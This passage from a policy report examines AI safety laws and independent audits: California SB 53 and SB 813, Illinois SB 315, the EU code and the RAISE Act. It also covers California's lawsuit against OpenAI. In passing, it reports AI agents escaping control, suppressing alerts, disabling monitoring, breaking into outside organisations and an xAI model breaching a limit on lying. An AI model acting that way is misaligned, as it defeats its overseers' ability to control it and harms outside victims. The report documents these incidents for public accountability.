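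Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had worked in support of SB 53, said that OpenAI had also used its litigation with Musk to subpoena his communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know who funded Encode and whether Musk was involved. Those could be legitimate questions in a lawsuit, but it's harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a safety bill to answer them.

Like SB 53, three other California bills lost their requirements for independent audits, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Two were on chatbot companions and one was on bias in health care. By July 2026, no bill requiring independent audits of AI had become law in the state.

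The committee attributed this to a missing framework rather than a lack of interest. It cited a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They wanted certified auditors who worked to clear standards and faced consequences for misconduct. Their description of the problem is fair, and close to what Anthropic's employee had argued against METR in 2024. It also gave the associations a reason to oppose every audit bill until the profession existed.

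### The European code and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

Signatories to the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to their own tests. The developer chooses and pays them. There are two exceptions:

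1. The developer can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.
2. The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is sensible in a field where METR can't hire fast enough. But a developer could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered poor access or wouldn't let evaluators publish their findings.

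OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant to outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It objected to the code as a whole and did not give outside evaluators as the reason.

The law behind the code is much stronger than any in the United States. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or send in experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can fine a developer solely for refusing it access to a model.

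OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's SB 53 and the European code, and kept its separate Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. The Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", those it uses internally. It provides for advice from external experts "as available and appropriate".

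Separating the two documents is understandable, since the laws define risk differently than OpenAI does. But it also means that the framework OpenAI has designated for SB 53 is the less ambitious one. If OpenAI dropped a stricter promise that was only in the Preparedness Framework, the state would have a harder case under SB 53 than if the promise had been in the designated framework.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to New York's RAISE Act that made it resemble SB 53, then signed it in December 2025. It takes effect in 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither New York nor California requires independent audits, and that New York's law does not protect whistleblowers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the Act while asking for a federal law.

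These American penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A fine at Europe's 3% ceiling would cost the same developer $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. Fines for several violations could add up to much more, and a public finding that a developer broke a safety law might hurt it more than the fine. Still, a million dollars would not deter a company that expected to gain a few weeks on a competitor by skipping a required step.

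### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and that summer it became the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The revenue threshold exempts start-ups from those duties, which weakens the usual complaint that big companies support regulation to keep small ones out.

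Most of the law follows SB 53. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as an annual check of whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant.

The developer hires the auditor, who must have expertise in frontier-model safety (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The lead auditor signs the report, which must describe any material departure from the law, the developer's explanation, the methods used,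 the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a redacted version of the report. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can also see the report. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and private citizens can't sue under it, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

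SB 315 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern, and give directors a quarterly summary. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, covered employees may also use a hotline run by the attorney general. These provisions come closer than OpenAI's 2024 policy to what the "Right to Warn" letter proposed, though a hotline at a prosecutor's office is not the independent expert body the letter described.

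The weakest part of the audit is its standard, because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed a framework that the developer wrote itself. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to allow two weeks of outside biological testing before each release, but allows only one. The auditor must report the departure. The developer can then change the promise to one week and publish the change with a justification within 30 days. If it keeps the new promise, the next audit could find no departures even though the testing is no better.

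An audit of this kind would have been useful even in cases the public already knows about. xAI released a coding model that broke the company's limit on lying, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. An auditor would have had to decide whether the release was a material departure and put the answer in a signed report, so xAI would not have been the only judge of its own exemption.

Under SB 315, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. It isn't clear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would count as a financial interest. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has agreed on those for frontier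 AI. Illinois has until 2028 to benefit from other people's work on them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315 before the governor signed it. They did so by the beginning of July, before the attack on Hugging Face, so they were not responding to it.

### California registers auditors but requires no audit

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills meant to create the auditing profession that the trade associations had found missing. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version also let the public report misconduct by auditors, and the state expected that version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

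SB 813 creates a more select group, called independent verification organisations. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a developer pay market rates to the organisation that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It also explicitly lets developers build or release a model without hiring such an organisation or undergoing an audit.

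Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it both "landmark" and "voluntary" in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Both words are defensible. The law gives developers a better way to prove their claims, and a state designation would help a customer or judge distinguish a serious assessor from a consultancy friendly to the developer, but a developer with something to hide can ignore the law.

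The bill changed a great deal on its way through the legislature, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show:

1. The first version let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If someone later sued over an injury, the court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.
2. The next version dropped that presumption and gave a new state commission the job of choosing the verifiers.
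3. By June 2026 the commission was also to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and a higher one for best practice.
4. The final version removed the commission and its two sets of standards. A state agency will instead set criteria for the verifiers and convene working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

The legislature had good reason to remove the legal presumption of care. Its removal made the bill better for people harmed by AI, and the presumption would have been dangerous if certifiers were lax. But removing it also took away the main reward for volunteering, although a court may still treat an audit as relevant evidence. In terms of Jovanovic's model, the first version would have raised what a company earned by proving its safety, while the final version mostly lowers the cost of doing so.

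The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June version unless the legislature amended it, and TechNet opposed it outright. The Chamber said that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, transport, finance and every other field that uses AI. TechNet feared conflicting rules in different states. Both objections had some force, and the committee responded to the first by suggesting more staff and a formal rule-making process. But both associations had complained a year earlier that AI auditors had no clear standards, and they then opposed a bill that proposed a public body to write some.

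Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the committee's list of supporters or opponents in July. Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI announced its support in the hours before Newsom signed, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. When OpenAI backed SB 813, the text was final and imposed no duty on the company. The bill was already voluntary when Anthropic endorsed it.

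### What Anthropic and Congress have proposed

Anthropic had by then asked for more than either state required. In March 2024 it said that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that nobody yet knew how to design it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that frontier models should have to be tested and audited, as aircraft are. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release if a model failed. Anthropic published a proposed law alongside his essay, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it at length.

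That June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one for checks twice a year. A discussion draft is only a request for comments, so it shows what some legislators would consider and does not bind companies.

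| Test | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer, from qualified evaluators |
| Who pays? | The developer hires the auditor | The developer may pay a market rate | The developer hires the verifier | Government or pooled money would help evaluators stay independent |
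| What may it see? | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the two agree | Unredacted materials, staff and records | The full risk report, the most capable models, and answers to questions |
| What may it publish? | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | The law requires reports on the verifier's methods, not its findings | The federal centre publishes combined findings | The evaluator publishes its own review, without confidential information |
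| What follows from a bad finding? | The attorney general can enforce the Act | No automatic consequence | The centre can refer the case to the US attorney general | Amodei wants the government to be able to stop a release |
| Can the company end it? | Not while the law covers it | Yes | Not while the law covers it | Not while the law covers it |

The federal draft would go beyond Illinois by having verifiers judge whether a developer's framework and precautions were adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed them. In the example of biological testing, a verifier could object that one week was too short. Adequacy is much harder to judge than compliance, and two competent verifiers might disagree about it.

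All four let the developer choose its overseer. Licensing excludes the least competent verifiers and gives the rest a licence they could lose, but a company can still choose the most lenient licensed verifier. Anthropic's suggestion of pooled money comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, where auditors were paid from a pool and the researchers also assigned them at random.

Anthropic's proposal was also less restrictive than some of the terms it later offered. Under the proposal, evaluators would generally be free to publish anything except confidential information, but in October Anthropic still reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. Anthropic might answer that an established, licensed evaluator deserves more trust than a new one. Its agreement with METR largely meets the standard it proposed for everyone.

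### Government testers and the right to refuse

The UK AI Security Institute and the American centre already test models, but only under voluntary agreements with individual developers. When the six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, no law in either country required a developer to submit a model before release. The American centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration reorganised and renamed it in June 2025. The federal draft would write its testing work into law.

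Voluntary testing has still produced useful work. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. The British institute looked for ways round the same product's safeguards against biological misuse. It received information and versions of the system unavailable to ordinary customers, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

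A developer has good reasons to accept this kind of help. Government testers may have classified knowledge of weapons that no private evaluator can match, they don't charge a fee, and paying customers want security flaws fixed. A developer would have less reason to agree if the testers were likely to recommend against a release, or if a rival could launch during the testing. In Europe, the AI Office can compel access.

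### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The defendants are OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation, which had promised his office a year earlier to put safety first. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, both under laws older and more general than SB 53.

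The first claim is unfair competition, which in California includes deceiving the public. OpenAI had said it tested dangerous models in secure environments under close monitoring. The state alleges that this was misleading because OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, broke its own policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The second claim is public nuisance, a harm to a whole community. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

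The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. One incident involved non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026.

The state is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, repayment of money obtained unfairly, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements or affected people instead. The court orders and the surrender of profits are a more serious threat to OpenAI than the penalties.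 An injunction could also require outside monitoring, though the reported requests do not mention it.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported the same reply.

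This argument has some merit. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations, and there are no reports that California has sued Anthropic. But OpenAI's incident was larger, and other companies' failures would not make a misleading statement by OpenAI true. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena that autumn. In the complaint, the state says that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Meanwhile, OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood to read transcripts in its offices. If the state's account is right, OpenAI was more open with outside groups whose access it could control than with an official who had a legal right to ask for information.

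That account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and companies often fight broad subpoenas without having anything unusual to hide. OpenAI also had reason to be careful, because the state was using its disclosures against it. Bonta cited the company's October report that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as the Associated Press noted. A developer that had found the same fault and said nothing would have given him less to cite. Laws that require every developer to report such incidents reduce the disadvantage of disclosing them, if regulators can detect the companies that stay silent.

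An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The agency can compel companies to produce documents and can sue them for deceiving consumers, so developers can't decline to take part. But it usually examines whether a company told the truth, so it would have little basis for a case against a developer that had promised little about safety.

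### Why companies support regulation

A developer may support a safety law because it wants to be careful but would fall behind its rivals if it were careful alone. A law that binds those rivals removes that disadvantage, much as the reciprocal promise to pause did in the example of two developers. A less charitable interpretation is that the developer wants mild rules that match what it already does, because they calm the public and make stricter laws seem unnecessary.

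| Measure | Required outside check | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Annual audit | Gave cautious support after amendments | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | None | Endorsed before it passed | Warned against state laws, then welcomed it |
| EU code (2025) | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Signed | Signed |
| RAISE Act (2025) | None | Welcomed when signed | Welcomed when signed |
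| SB 315 (2026) | Annual audit from 2028 | Backed before signing | Backed before signing |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | None | Endorsed in August | Endorsed hours before signing |

SB 315 is the best evidence for the kinder interpretation. Both companies supported an audit that they could not cancel, when they could have asked Illinois to copy California's disclosure law or kept quiet. The audit is a modest burden, since the auditor will mostly check whether they keep their own promises and won't begin until 2028. But OpenAI had opposed a bill with an annual audit two years earlier, so its position did change.

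Anthropic's record fits that interpretation better than OpenAI's. It supported SB 53 when no major competitor would, and its chief executive has asked for a power to block model releases, including his own company's. Opponents can reply that asking for a strict law carries little risk while Congress shows no sign of passing one. Anthropic's more cautious response to SB 1047, the strictest bill that reached a governor's desk, lends some support to that reply. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* drew the same contrast.

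OpenAI's timing fits the less charitable interpretation. It opposed or warned against bills while legislators could still change them, asked California to accept voluntary agreements as compliance, and welcomed four laws only when they were almost certain to be enacted or already signed. SB 315 is the main exception. A company may also sincerely prefer one national law to 50 state laws, and complying with several sets of rules costs money that could be spent on safety.

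Whether that preference displaces stricter rules depends on whether states can enforce their own laws until a national law passes. In 2025 several large technology companies supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, without a federal safety law to replace them. Amodei argued publicly against it, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If the moratorium had passed, Illinois could not have enforced the only audit requirement in the country.

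Political spending follows the same pattern. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first public target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, but the company can't easily claim that his campaign against the sponsor of a safety law is unrelated to its views. Meta set up its own political groups and promised them tens of millions of dollars.

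In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Leading the Future had announced at least five times as much. The donation was a costly way for Anthropic to ask for rules that would apply to itself. It does not prove that Anthropic wants an auditor it cannot choose, because a donation can help pass a law and also buy influence over its details.

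Federal lobbying reports are less informative. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, but the reports list the subjects that lobbyists discussed, not what they asked for. A company could spend the same amount to strengthen an audit clause or to remove it. If legislators published the amendments that each developer requests, readers would know, for example, who had asked California to take the audit out of SB 53.
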